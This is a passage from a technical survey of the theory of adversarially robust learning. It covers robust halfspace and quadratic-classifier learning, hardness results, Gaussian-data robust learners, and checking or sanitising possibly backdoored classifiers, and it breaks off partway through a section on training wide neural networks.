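A low convex loss does not guarantee few errors, because one badly misclassified example can outweigh many correct ones. When some halfspace makes no errors, it is still feasible to minimise the number of errors directly. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for this realizable case that works with almost any perturbation set.

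A weight vector w is a solution if y(w·z) > 0 for every training example and every z in U(x). There may be infinitely many of these conditions, but each is linear in w, so the solutions form a convex set. The algorithm searches for one with the ellipsoid method:

1. Keep a region, shaped like a stretched ball, that contains the solutions.
2. Test the w at its centre by looking for a perturbation that this w gets wrong. If none exists, stop.
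3. If the centre fails at some z, every solution still satisfies y(w·z) > 0. Discard the half of the region that violates this condition, enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid, and repeat.

For example, suppose the centre is w = (1, −1.8) and the training set contains x = (1, 0.5) with label +1. The margin at x is 0.1, but the worst point within distance 0.1 of x in the maximum norm is (0.9, 0.6), where the margin is −0.18. The algorithm can therefore discard every w for which 0.9w₁ + 0.6w₂ is not positive.

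About d²b rounds are enough, where b is the number of binary digits needed to write the data and the solution. When U(x) is a norm ball, the dual-norm formula carries out step 2. For other sets, an efficient separation oracle is enough. This is a routine that either confirms that a given point lies in U(x) or returns a plane separating the point from U(x). U(x) need not be convex, because a halfspace that classifies every point of U(x) correctly also classifies every weighted average of those points correctly. If U(x) is not convex, the oracle must work for its convex hull, the set of all such averages.

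Montasser and colleagues also proved a near-converse. Any efficient method for computing a halfspace's robust loss on U(x) yields an efficient approximate separation oracle for U(x). If no such oracle exists, even checking the robust loss of a single linear classifier is intractable.

A halfspace that minimises the robust empirical risk also does well on new data, so learning halfspaces does not require the majority votes of the previous section. When U(x) is the same symmetric convex shape around every x, the robust losses of halfspaces have VC dimension at most d + 1, no more than that of the halfspaces themselves. About (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are then enough for the robust empirical risk of every halfspace to be within ε of its robust risk, with probability at least 1 − δ.

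### Random label noise

A single wrong label can make the ellipsoid method discard the region that contains the true solution. Montasser and colleagues showed how to learn despite wrong labels if they are random. They assume that some halfspace is robustly correct on the clean data, and that each label is then flipped at random with the same probability η < 1/2. No classifier can have an error rate below η on such labels, so the aim is a robust error of at most η + ε.

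Their method replaces the number of errors with a convex loss made of two straight pieces. For weights with ‖w‖\* at most 1 and margin s, the loss is

- (1 − λ)(1 − s/r) if s ≤ r,
- λ(1 − s/r) if s > r,

where λ is a number just above η. With λ = 0 this is a version of the hinge loss, which stops rewarding a correct answer once its margin reaches r. Noise makes the hinge loss unreliable, since an example with a flipped label incurs a larger penalty the more confidently the classifier gives the true label.

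The second piece cancels this effect. Let η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, and suppose the margin for the true label increases by r beyond the threshold. With probability 0.1 the label is wrong and the loss rises by 0.9. With probability 0.9 it is right and the loss falls by 0.1. The rise and the fall each contribute 0.09 to the average loss and cancel out, so confident, correct predictions have no net effect on training.

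A form of stochastic gradient descent minimises this loss in time polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/r and 1/(1 − 2η), for inputs of size at most 1. The main theorem is stated for robustness at the full radius r, but the bound used to prove it holds only at r/2. According to a remark, the method can achieve robustness at radius (1 − c)r for any constant c > 0.

The cancellation relies on a noise model in which every label is equally likely to flip, but real labelling mistakes tend to concentrate on ambiguous inputs.

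### Arbitrary noise

In the agnostic case, any pattern of errors is possible. Even ordinary learning (r = 0) is then intractable for halfspaces, even if the learner only has to do slightly better than chance. For proper learners, this assumes P ≠ NP. So allowing a fixed error such as ε = 0.1 does not make worst-case training easy for the 0–1 loss of halfspaces.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, made the problem solvable by relaxing it in two ways. Let OPT be the lowest robust risk of any halfspace at radius r. Their learner must output a halfspace whose robust risk at the slightly smaller radius (1 − ν)r is at most (1 + τ)OPT + ε. Since OPT is at most 1, setting τ = ε makes this bound at most OPT + 2ε. The output is then an approximate minimiser, except that its risk is measured at radius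 (1 − ν)r while OPT is measured at radius r.

The algorithm uses an online learner that makes at most M mistakes on examples that some halfspace classifies correctly with enough margin:

1. Start with an empty list, and run the online learner on the list to get a halfspace.
2. Find the training examples on which this halfspace is not robust at the smaller radius. If there are none, output the halfspace.
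3. Otherwise, toss a coin to decide whether to stop and output it anyway. If not, add one of the failed examples to the list at random and return to step 1, stopping in any case after M + 1 additions.

A failed example would mislead the online learner if the best halfspace also gets it wrong. But if the current halfspace fails on more than (1 + τ) times as many examples as the best one, then with probability at least τ/2, the best halfspace gets a randomly chosen failure right. Allowing for the coin, a run succeeds with probability at least (τ/4)^(M+1). The full method repeats the run often enough to expect a success and keeps the best result. With M = 10 and τ = 0.1, this would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ runs, so the algorithm matters for theory rather than practice.

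Both the mistake bound M and the running time depend on the norm. The table covers the ℓp norms, which take the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the absolute changes. The Euclidean norm has p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p grows. Inputs have size at most 1 in the chosen norm.

| Norm | Mistake bound M, up to a constant | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp, 2 ≤ p < ∞ | (p − 1)/(ν²r²) | (1/τ)^O(p/(ν²r²)) × a polynomial in d/ε |
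| Maximum norm | (log d)/(ν²r²) | d^O(log(1/τ)/(ν²r²)) × a polynomial in 1/ε |

With ν and τ fixed at 0.1, the main factor is 2^O(1/r²) in the Euclidean norm and d^O(1/r²) in the maximum norm. If the hidden constants were 1, these factors would be about 10³⁰ and 10³⁴⁹ for a radius of 0.1 and the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10. Both fall as r grows, because a halfspace that tolerates larger perturbations has a wider gap around its boundary, and the learner needs fewer corrections to find a similar one.

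### Why the maximum norm is harder

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the gap between the norms is unavoidable for proper learners, assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis states that no subexponential-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. If the hypothesis holds, then for some small constant ν, no proper learner that guarantees a robust risk of at most 1.5 × OPT + ε in the maximum norm can reduce the exponent of d below the order of 1/r².

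The proof starts from Label Cover, the problem of choosing a label for each of k nodes so that the labels in certain groups of Δ nodes agree. Exhaustive search takes time of order Nᵏ, up to a constant in the exponent, where N is the size of the instance. Under the hypothesis, no method is much faster, even for approximate solutions. The reduction represents a choice of labels by k weights, each proportional to 1/k. Some of the training inputs attach random signs to these weights and add them up, with one sign per group if its labels agree and separate signs if they do not:

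- If all groups agree, the sum has k/Δ terms of size Δ/k, and its typical size is √(Δ/k).
- If no two nodes in any group agree, it has k terms of size 1/k, and its typical size is only √(1/k).

Agreement therefore makes the margin larger by a factor of √Δ. Both margins are of order 1/√k, so k is of order 1/r², and a learner that improved on the exponent 1/r² would also solve Label Cover faster than exhaustive search. Earlier reductions checked only a few weights at a time and could give margins of order 1/k at most.

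For the Euclidean norm, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) had already proved a nearly matching hardness result, with an exponent of order 1/r² under the same hypothesis. That result holds for any constant in place of 1.5, and even if the learner's output only has to be correct on unperturbed inputs. The proof for the maximum norm covers neither extension, because it cannot reach a factor of 2 or more and applies only when ν is small.

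All these lower bounds concern proper learners. In 2020 Diakonikolas and colleagues wrote that the obvious open question is whether improper learners can be much faster. The bounds also assume that the inputs can have any distribution, and learners can do much better when the inputs are Gaussian or log-concave.

### Quadratic classifiers

A degree-2 polynomial threshold function (PTF) classifies x by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Ordinary training of a degree-2 PTF is hardly more difficult than training a halfspace. The polynomial is linear in its coefficients, so a linear program can find a quadratic that fits the data perfectly if one exists. Robust training is different because the adversary changes x, which changes all the products of coordinates together along a curved surface.

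Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, studied quadratic classifiers under the maximum norm. Attacking a classifier sign(p) at a point x with label y means maximising the quadratic −y·p(x + z) over all z in the cube of radius r, which is NP-hard. Most approximation algorithms for such problems accept a somewhat lower value, but an attack depends on the sign of the polynomial, and even a slightly lower value may have the wrong sign.

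Awasthi and colleagues relax the radius instead. Their routine finds a point within γr of x where the value is at least as high as anywhere within r, for some factor γ ≥ 1. It therefore either finds an adversarial example within γr or certifies that none exists within r. They relax robust learning in the same way. If some classifier in the class has robust risk 0 at radius r, a γ-approximate robust learner must output, in polynomial time, a member of the class with robust risk at most ε at radius r/γ. Halfspaces achieve γ = 1, with no loss of radius.

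For quadratics, the routine relies on a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem whose unknowns are in effect vectors that appear only through their inner products:

1. **Relax.** Replace each number zᵢ by a vector uᵢ of length at most r, and each product zᵢzⱼ by the inner product uᵢ·uⱼ. In the linear terms, replace zᵢ by uᵢ·u₀, where u₀ has length 1.
2. **Solve.** Every real perturbation corresponds to a choice of vectors, so the optimum of the relaxed problem is at least the true maximum. If it is negative, the classifier is robust at x.
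3. **Round.** Otherwise, draw a random Gaussian vector perpendicular to u₀, and set zᵢ to uᵢ·u₀ plus the inner product of uᵢ with the random vector. The average of zᵢzⱼ is exactly uᵢ·uⱼ, so the average value of the polynomial equals the relaxed optimum. A few draws are usually enough to find a point at least this good.

The rounded point may lie outside the cube. Each coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation at most r, and the largest of d such coordinates is of order r√(log d), so γ is O(√(log d)). For d = 3,072, rounding could extend the radius to roughly 4r.

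An example is p(x) = 1.2 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ at x = 0, with label +1 and radius 1. The lowest value of p in the cube is 0.2, for example at (1, 1, −1), so the classifier is robust. The relaxation can replace the coordinates with three unit vectors at 120° to one another, which makes every inner product −1/2 and lowers the value to 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so it cannot certify the classifier. But a slightly larger cube contains an adversarial example, since p is −0.01 at (1.1, 1.1, −1.1).

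Awasthi and colleagues learn a quadratic classifier by running the ellipsoid method on the polynomial's coefficients and using this attack to test each candidate. They run the attack for radius r/γ, so any error it finds lies within r and rules out part of the search region. When the attack finds no more errors, the classifier is robust at radius r/γ on the whole sample. The VC dimension is about d², so the method needs on the order of d²/ε² examples.

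The difficulty again depends on the norm. Maximising a quadratic over a Euclidean ball is a standard problem with polynomial-time algorithms, even if the quadratic is not concave. The same learning method then works with essentially no loss of radius.

### How much radius an efficient learner must lose

In the maximum norm, some loss of radius is probably unavoidable. Awasthi and colleagues reduce from quadratic programming, the problem of maximising q(x) = Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all x with coordinates ±1. Suppose it is hard to tell whether the maximum of q is below s or above sH, for some factor H. They add one coordinate t to the input and consider the classifier sign(q(x) − t).

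At the point x = 0, t = 2r, the correct label is −1. Within radius r, t can fall to r, while q can rise to r² times its maximum. With r = 1/s, the classifier is therefore robust if the maximum is below s. If the maximum is above sH, then q can exceed rH/γ² even within the smaller radius r/γ. When γ is below √(H/2), this value is more than 2r, which is enough to change the label.

With only this one example, a learner could still avoid the problem by choosing a different classifier, such as one that answers −1 everywhere. The reduction therefore includes on the order of d² other labelled points, placed so that any quadratic that fits them is close to a multiple of q(x) − t. An efficient learner whose γ was smaller than √H by a large enough constant factor would then distinguish the two cases of the quadratic program.

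Arora and colleagues proved in 2005 that H can be as large as some fixed power of log d, assuming that NP problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms, which run in time 2^((log d)^c) for a constant c. Robustly learning degree-2 PTFs is therefore hard if γ grows more slowly than some small power of log d. The best known algorithm for quadratic programming has an approximation factor of order log d, which matches γ = √(log d), so finding a better robust learner of this kind would require progress on quadratic programming, a well-studied problem.

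A second theorem of Awasthi and colleagues concerns learners that must be robust at the same perturbation radius as the classifier they are compared with. Even if some degree-2 PTF has robust risk 0, no efficient algorithm can always find one with robust risk below 1/4, unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with errors only on "yes" instances. Allowing a fixed error ε below 1/4 therefore does not make the problem tractable in the worst case. Ordinary training on the same kind of data is easy, so the hardness comes entirely from the perturbations. This theorem also does not cover improper learners, because its proof relies on the output being a quadratic.

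The result also limits how far the ellipsoid approach for halfspaces can extend. Montasser and colleagues note that their method extends to linear classifiers on transformed inputs if the convex hull of the transformed perturbation set has an efficient separation oracle. If the transformation lists all products of at most two coordinates, these classifiers are the degree-2 PTFs. The convex hull of the transformed cube therefore has no efficient separation oracle unless NP equals RP.

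### How strong the assumptions are

P ≠ NP is the weakest of the assumptions used here. The proofs require the slightly stronger assumption NP ≠ RP because a learner that draws random examples is a randomised algorithm. Most researchers believe that randomness adds no essential power to polynomial-time computation, which would make the two assumptions equivalent.

The absence of quasi-polynomial algorithms for NP is a stronger claim, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is stronger still. The gap version of the hypothesis implies the ordinary one, but nobody has proved the reverse. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that whether the reverse holds is closely related to an old open question about how short a proof can be if a verifier reads only a few random places in it. They also leave open whether the ordinary hypothesis is enough to prove their theorem.

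If the gap version were false, the lower bound for halfspaces in the maximum norm would no longer follow, and a much faster proper learner might exist for that norm. The 2019 bound for the Euclidean norm would weaken only slightly, because the ordinary hypothesis still implies it with an exponent slightly below the order of 1/r². The theorem about degree-2 PTFs with no loss of radius would still hold.

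### A semidefinite attack on small networks

Awasthi and colleagues also adapted their attack to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Since max(0, t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and |t| is the largest value of yt for y between −1 and 1, part of the network's output becomes a quadratic in z and the new variables y. The remaining terms are concave in z, so the relaxation can include them directly. The attack has no general guarantee on γ for networks, but it can be compared with PGD.

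The experiments used a network with 1,024 hidden units, adversarially trained on MNIST at radius 0.3, and randomly chosen test images. The semidefinite attack succeeded on 297 of 300 images for which PGD had found an adversarial example and on 244 of 800 for which PGD had failed. At radius 0.01, it succeeded on all 138 images where PGD had succeeded and on 45 more among the 100 that looked most vulnerable.

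So PGD overestimated the robustness of a network trained to resist it, although more steps or restarts might have found some of the examples it missed. The semidefinite attack is too slow to replace PGD in training. Solving each semidefinite program took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer, so one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take more than four months.

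## Learning robust classifiers when the data are Gaussian

The hardness results for halfspaces allow the inputs to have any distribution, including one that encodes a hard problem. There is much less room for such encodings if the input's coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, prove that robust learning against perturbations in the Euclidean norm then takes little longer than ordinary learning, for halfspaces and for much more complicated classifiers. The tasks with a secret key or secret directions don't contradict this, because their inputs are not Gaussian.

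### Boundary volume and surface area

The boundary volume of a classifier at radius r is the probability that a random input lies within distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently. It does not depend on the correct labels. For the halfspace x₁ ≥ 0, it is the probability that x₁ lies between −r and r, which is about 0.8r when r is small, or 8% at r = 0.1.

The robust risk is at most the classification error plus the boundary volume. Suppose the adversary can move x to a point z that the classifier mislabels. Either the classifier already mislabels x, which counts as an ordinary error, or it labels x correctly and z differently, which puts x in the boundary volume. With two labels, the converse also holds, because a classifier that gives x and z different labels must mislabel one of them. The robust risk is therefore at least as large as each of the two terms, so their sum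 is at most twice the robust risk. A halfspace with 5% error and 8% boundary volume has a robust risk between 8% and 13%.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a similar decomposition for excess risk, the amount by which a classifier's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk. It also finds that the two terms can conflict. For some attack sizes, a method whose ordinary error falls as fast as possible with more data does not reduce its error under attack as fast as possible.

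Gaussian surface area is the limit of the boundary volume divided by 2r as r shrinks to 0. For the halfspace x₁ ≥ 0 it is about 0.4. A small surface area does not guarantee a small boundary volume at larger radii. For example, if a classifier answers 1 only inside a disc of radius 0.001 in the plane, the region from which an adversary can cross the edge by moving 0.1 is about 25 times larger than an estimate based on the length of the disc's edge. Lange and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, under which a classifier has boundary profile K if its boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r.

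### Polynomial regression and its fragile output

The standard way to learn from noisy labels on Gaussian data is to fit a polynomial. With labels 0 and 1, the method has two steps:

1. Among all polynomials P of degree at most k, find one that minimises the average of |P(x) − y| over the training examples. This is a linear program with about dᵏ unknown coefficients.
2. Draw a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, and label x as 1 if P(x) ≥ t.

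If P(x) = 0.8 and the correct label is 1, the second step makes an error only when t is above 0.8, which happens a fifth of the time. This error probability equals |P(x) − y|, so a small average difference gives a small average error.

The method competes with any classifier f that some polynomial of degree k approximates to within ε on average. Such a polynomial exists if the boundary of f has a small surface area, Γ. Averaging f over copies of x with added Gaussian noise of size σ changes f only near its boundary, so the average change is at most of order σΓ. The averaging also shrinks the degree-j part of f by a factor of (1 − σ²)^(j/2). With σ = 0.1, parts of degree 1,000 or more keep less than 1% of their size, so the averaged function is close to a polynomial of lower degree.

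Setting σ to about ε/Γ gives a degree of about Γ²/ε². In *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026) proved a running time of d^Õ(Γ²/ε²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The original 2008 analysis had ε⁴ in place of ε². Since a classifier with boundary profile K has surface area at most K, the method learns such classifiers in time d^Õ(K²/ε²).

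The output, however, is only the sign of a polynomial minus a threshold, and such a classifier can be fragile. For example, an adversary can change the sign of the product x₁x₂…x₁₀₀ by pushing the coordinate closest to zero past it, and one of the 100 coordinates is usually very close. At radius 0.01, the boundary volume is 55%, compared with 0.8% for a halfspace. With 1/ε² coordinates, the boundary volume is already a constant at radius ε².

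An accurate classifier can still be fragile in this way. Suppose we reverse any classifier's answers in parallel stripes that are 0.0001 wide and 0.01 apart. Only about 1% of the answers change, but every input is now within 0.005 of a point with a different label.

### A robust learner for halfspaces

Lange and Vasilyan fixed this problem for halfspaces in 2025, in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*. Their result covers any input distribution, Gaussian or not, that is log-concave with mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

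Their algorithm uses random noise as a stand-in for the adversary. The noise sensitivity at x is the probability that x changes its label when Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10r is added to every coordinate. A point is isolated if this probability is high, so that most of its noisy copies have the other label. The algorithm has three stages:

1. **Regression with constraints.** Fit a polynomial as before, but require a low average noise sensitivity and few isolated points. After a slight relaxation, both requirements are convex in the coefficients. A known polynomial approximation to the best halfspace meets them, so they cost almost no accuracy.
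2. **Rounding.** A random threshold gives a low error, a low noise sensitivity and few isolated points on average, but perhaps no single threshold gives all three. Some weighted mixture of four thresholds does. To turn the mixture into one classifier, cut the space into four parallel slabs whose probabilities equal the weights, and use a different threshold in each.
3. **Local correction.** Estimate the noise sensitivity at each input, and reverse the label if the input is isolated.

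The slabs lie perpendicular to a random direction. In high dimensions, projecting a set that is not too small onto almost any direction gives a nearly Gaussian distribution, so each slab contains a roughly proportional share of the errors and of the fragile points. A mixture of about 1/ε² random thresholds would be simpler to find, but it would need far more slabs, and every cut adds boundary.

The correction stage works because the noise is ten times as wide as the adversary's reach, r. Suppose that fewer than 10% of the noisy copies of x have a different label from x, and let x′ be any point within r of x. The distributions of noisy copies around x and x′ differ by about 4%, so at most about 14% of the copies of x′ have a different label from x. If x′ has a different label from x, then at least about 86% of its copies disagree with its label, and the corrector reverses that label. If x′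 has the same label as x, the corrector leaves it unchanged. After correction, every point within r of x therefore has the same label. Most inputs satisfy the 10% condition because the average noise sensitivity is low. The corrector is a form of randomised smoothing, a practical defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of an input.

If opt is the error of the best halfspace, the output has error at most opt + O(ε) and boundary volume O(r + ε). The running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), the same as for polynomial regression without robustness. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, it also matches the statistical query lower bound for ordinary agnostic learning of halfspaces. (The paper's informal statement gives a boundary volume of O(r), but the formal theorem includes the ε.)

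The formal theorem also requires ε to be at least d^(−1/7), because the rounding stage relies on high dimension. For ε = 0.1, the input must therefore have at least ten million coordinates, and even a quadratic polynomial in that many variables has about 5 × 10¹³ coefficients.

A proper learner would be robust automatically, because it outputs a halfspace and every halfspace has a small boundary volume. When Lange and Vasilyan wrote, the best proper learner for Gaussian inputs had a running-time exponent of order 1/ε⁴. Lange and colleagues report that Tikhonov and Vasilyan have since reduced this to about log(1/ε)/ε². A proper learner for Gaussian data is therefore now about as fast as the three-stage method. For general log-concave data with light tails, Lange and Vasilyan knew of no proper agnostic learner that avoids exponential time.

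### Checking a classifier from an untrusted trainer

A company that trains a model for a customer could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets the company change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Under cryptographic assumptions, the company can make the backdoor undetectable by any efficient test, even one with full access to the model.

The classifiers of Lange and Vasilyan have a fixed format, which makes them easier to check. Their verifier takes a classifier and an input x, checks the format, and then runs a robustness test at x that relies on that format. It never accepts an input that has a differently labelled point within distance r. If the trainer used the algorithm, the verifier accepts all but a fraction O(r + ε) of inputs.

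This is consistent with the coNP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, because the verifier handles only one kind of classifier and may reject some robust inputs.

The guarantee assumes that P equals BPP, which is commonly believed and means that randomness adds no essential power to polynomial-time computation. The assumption is needed because noise sensitivity is usually estimated by drawing random samples. A customer who carries out part of the construction can avoid the assumption, but the verifier then has a small probability of being unreliable. That part requires no training data. In either case, the customer still has to trust the trainer's claim that the error is close to the best achievable.

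### Every classifier with a small boundary

The local corrector does not extend far beyond halfspaces. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only in a band between two parallel planes r/100 apart. Its boundary volume is O(r), but noise of size 10r almost always moves a point out of the band. Every point in the band is therefore isolated, and the corrector erases the whole band. This loses too much accuracy if ε is much smaller than the probability of the band.

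Lange and colleagues replace the corrector with a constraint that limits the adversary directly, and their method works for every classifier with boundary profile K. The natural first choice of constraint cannot be checked efficiently. It would require the fitted polynomial P to have an average gap below about Kr between its highest and lowest values within distance r of x. A threshold t gives different labels inside that ball only if t lies between these two values, so for a random threshold, the average boundary volume is at most the average gap. But checking the constraint involves maximising a polynomial over a ball, which is easy for quadratics but NP-hard in general.

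A fixed limit on the slope of P everywhere would be easy to check, but it would make P inaccurate near the decision boundary, where P has to rise from about 0 to about 1.

Their solution is to fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate, a, which roughly represents distance to the boundary. The predictor is Q(x, 0), while Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) serve as upper and lower bounds on its values near x. The bounds are valid if, at every point,

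‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a.

The left side is the steepest slope of Q in any direction of x, and the right side is its slope in a.

To see why this bounds the predictor, let z be any point within r of x. Along the straight line from (x, r) to (z, 0), a falls by r while the first argument moves by at most r. That movement can raise Q by no more than the fall in a lowers it, so Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). The same argument along the line from (x, −r) to (z, 0) gives Q(z, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r). Every value of the predictor on the ball therefore lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r), and computing these two bounds requires no search.

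The argument works for any smooth function. For example, for the one-dimensional predictor x², we can use Q(x, a) = (1 + x²)eᵃ − 1. Its slope in a is (1 + x²)eᵃ, and its slope in x has size 2|x|eᵃ, which is never larger. At x = 0.5 with r = 0.1, the interval runs from 0.131 to 0.381, while the true range of x² between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.16 to 0.36. The interval is enough to prove that a threshold of 0.5 is safe at this input. A threshold of 0.37 is also safe, but the interval is too loose to show it.

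The condition is convex in the coefficients of Q, so an algorithm can impose it during training. The training data contain labels but no distances to the boundary, so the algorithm can fit Q to the data only at a = 0. For other values of a, it relies on the slope condition and on a bound of order Kr on the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r). Lange and colleagues credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing the extra coordinate.

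### Why a suitable polynomial exists

The constraints are useful only if an accurate polynomial satisfies them. For any f with boundary profile K, let B(x, a) be the classifier obtained by expanding the region that f labels 1 by a distance a, or shrinking it if a is negative. The average of B(x, r) − B(x, −r) is the boundary volume of f, which is at most Kr. B also satisfies a version of the slope condition, because any point that can reach a region by moving a distance u lies inside that region once it is expanded by u.

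B jumps between 0 and 1, so it is not a polynomial. Averaging it over Gaussian noise of size σ makes it smooth and preserves the slope condition, but loses accuracy of order Kσ. With σ of order ε/K, the loss is at most ε. Discarding the parts of degree above k then gives a polynomial that slightly violates the slope condition.

The algorithm therefore allows a very small average violation and smooths its final polynomial once more, which turns the bound on the average violation into one that holds throughout the ball around almost every input. This requires an average squared violation below about e^(−r²/σ²). Discarding degrees above k leaves a violation of about e^(−σ²k), so k must be at least about r²/σ⁴, or K⁴r²/ε⁴. The accuracy requirement adds a term of about K²/ε².

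The final step converts the polynomial into a classifier. Three thresholds are now enough, because only two quantities have to be small at once, the error and the probability that the threshold falls inside the interval at x. A theorem on fair division of several measures shows how to cut the space into strips, using at most 24 cuts, so that the parts have the right shares of each measure. This division replaces the random projection and removes the requirement that ε be at least d^(−1/7).

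### Running time and what it means

Let opt_K be the lowest classification error of any classifier with boundary profile K, and assume that K is at least 1 and r at most 1/K. The algorithm returns a classifier with error at most opt_K + ε and boundary volume O(Kr) in time

d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

If Kr is at most of order ε, this is d^Õ(K²/ε²), the same as for polynomial regression. For larger r, it is at most d^Õ(K²/ε⁴). The table uses this general bound, and its last column gives statistical query lower bounds for agnostic learning without a robustness requirement.

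| Classifiers | Boundary profile K | Running time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with profile K | K | d^Õ(K²/ε⁴) | d^Ω(K²/ε²) |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | O(√(log m)) | d^Õ(log m/ε⁴) | d^Ω(log m/log log m + 1/ε²) |
| Any Boolean function of m halfspaces | O(m) | d^Õ(m²/ε⁴) | d^Ω(m²/ε²) |
| Convex sets | O(d^(1/4)) | d^Õ(√d/ε⁴) | 2^Ω(√d + (log d)/ε²) |

An intersection of halfspaces has a small boundary because faces close to the origin cut each other short, and faces far from it lie where inputs are rare. The sign of a product of m coordinates is also a Boolean function of m halfspaces, but its profile grows in proportion to m.

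Setting ε = Kr gives a classifier with robust risk at most opt_K + O(Kr) in time d^Õ(1/r²). A classifier's robust risk is never below its ordinary error, so opt_K is at most the lowest robust risk in the class. The robust risk of the output is therefore within O(Kr) of this minimum, so the algorithm efficiently finds an approximate minimiser of a fixed accuracy. A smaller ε does not improve the accuracy beyond order Kr.

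The running time is polynomial in d only when K and ε are fixed, so the algorithm is efficient only in a narrow sense. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the degree would be about 100 even if all the hidden factors were 1. A polynomial of degree 100 in only 20 variables has about 3 × 10²² coefficients, and halving ε multiplies the degree by at least 4. For convex sets, K grows with d, so the running time is not polynomial even for a fixed ε.

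The constants in the proof also matter, because the bound on the boundary volume includes about 19r for the 24 cuts alone and so exceeds 1 at r = 0.1. Each exact operation on real numbers counts as one step in the running time, which is more generous than the finite-precision model in which Bastounis and colleagues proved that some minimisers are not computable.

The lower bounds suggest that most of this complexity comes from learning with arbitrary label noise. For small radii, robustness increases the exponent of the best possible statistical query method for the whole class by at most logarithmic factors.

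The theorem also assumes that the data are Gaussian, which photographs are not. Lange and colleagues extend the result to strongly log-concave distributions, meaning roughly those whose density falls off at least as fast as some Gaussian's in every direction. The extension relies on a theorem about polynomial approximation that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026.

### Correcting a classifier without assuming a distribution

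Without assumptions about the inputs, learning an arbitrary classifier with a small boundary can take exponentially many examples, because such classifiers can assign any combination of labels to exponentially many well-separated points.

Starting from an existing classifier avoids this problem. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, studied how to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their method combines the model's outputs on several related inputs and works, for example, if the model without its backdoor is a linear function or a low-degree polynomial.

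Zampetakis (2026) presented a more general approach, developed with Cai, Mamali, Sotiraki and Yu, in *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*. The motivating example is a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications and wants to know whether it is safe to use. A sanitiser can query the classifier f at any input and draw random inputs from the data distribution. It must either reject f as too risky or return a classifier that agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs and is robust to small perturbations. The sanitiser must accept f if it belongs to a specified class, such as the classifiers with a small boundary.

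The option to reject comes from testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) calls such algorithms "self-certifying" because they check whether their own assumptions hold. A sanitiser may accept an f with a large boundary, provided that the classifier it returns is robust and close to f. It therefore does not have to determine whether f has a small boundary, which is hard to test.

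According to the abstract of the talk at a workshop of the theory conference STOC (2026), the attainable ε depends on the size of the boundary, and no sanitiser for all classifiers with a small boundary can achieve an arbitrarily small ε. If the boundary is also smooth, any ε is attainable. The results cover halfspaces and polynomial threshold functions too.

Lange and colleagues compare this work with their own. A sanitiser needs no assumption about the data distribution, but its output is robust only at a radius √d times smaller than the radius in the promise about f. In 3,072 dimensions, a promise at radius 1 becomes a guarantee at radius 0.018. This loss is unavoidable in the distribution-free setting, up to logarithmic factors. One would expect a factor of this size if the correction used random noise, because noise of size s in every coordinate moves a point by about s√d, while a vote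 over noisy copies is stable only under shifts of about s.

The Gaussian learner keeps the original radius and can also be used to sanitise an untrusted classifier. A customer labels fresh Gaussian inputs with the classifier and then learns a replacement from these labels. The replacement has boundary volume O(Kr) whether or not the original was robust. If the original is close to some classifier with boundary profile K, the replacement also agrees with the original on most inputs. This limits what a backdoor can do without the customer having to detect it, but the replacement may still give wrong answers on some of the inputs that trigger the backdoor.

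## When robust training of neural networks succeeds

Adversarial training of an ordinary neural network has no general guarantee, but it provably reaches a low training loss if each hidden layer has enough units. For some networks with one hidden layer, robust training can also be rewritten as a convex problem. Both kinds of result apply only to the training examples.

### Why very wide networks are easier to train

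*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) studies a ReLU network with H trained layers of m units each. Its theorem covers any attack that replaces each input x with a point of U(x). If a training step takes a layer's weights further than B/√m from their random starting values, where B is a chosen limit, the algorithm moves them back to within that distance. If m is at least of order both B⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and d², then within about B²H²/ε² steps training produces at least one network whose loss against the attack is at most ε above the lowest robust loss possible with weights within that distance.

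The argument has four steps:

1. A wide network's output is the sum of a great many small contributions, so tiny coordinated changes to the weights can change the output a lot. The weights never have to move far.
2. Tiny changes switch few ReLU units on or off. In a network with one trained layer, the output at any fixed input is linear in the weights as long as no unit switches, so a convex loss is nearly convex in the weights. Deeper networks are also nearly linear in the weights close to the start.
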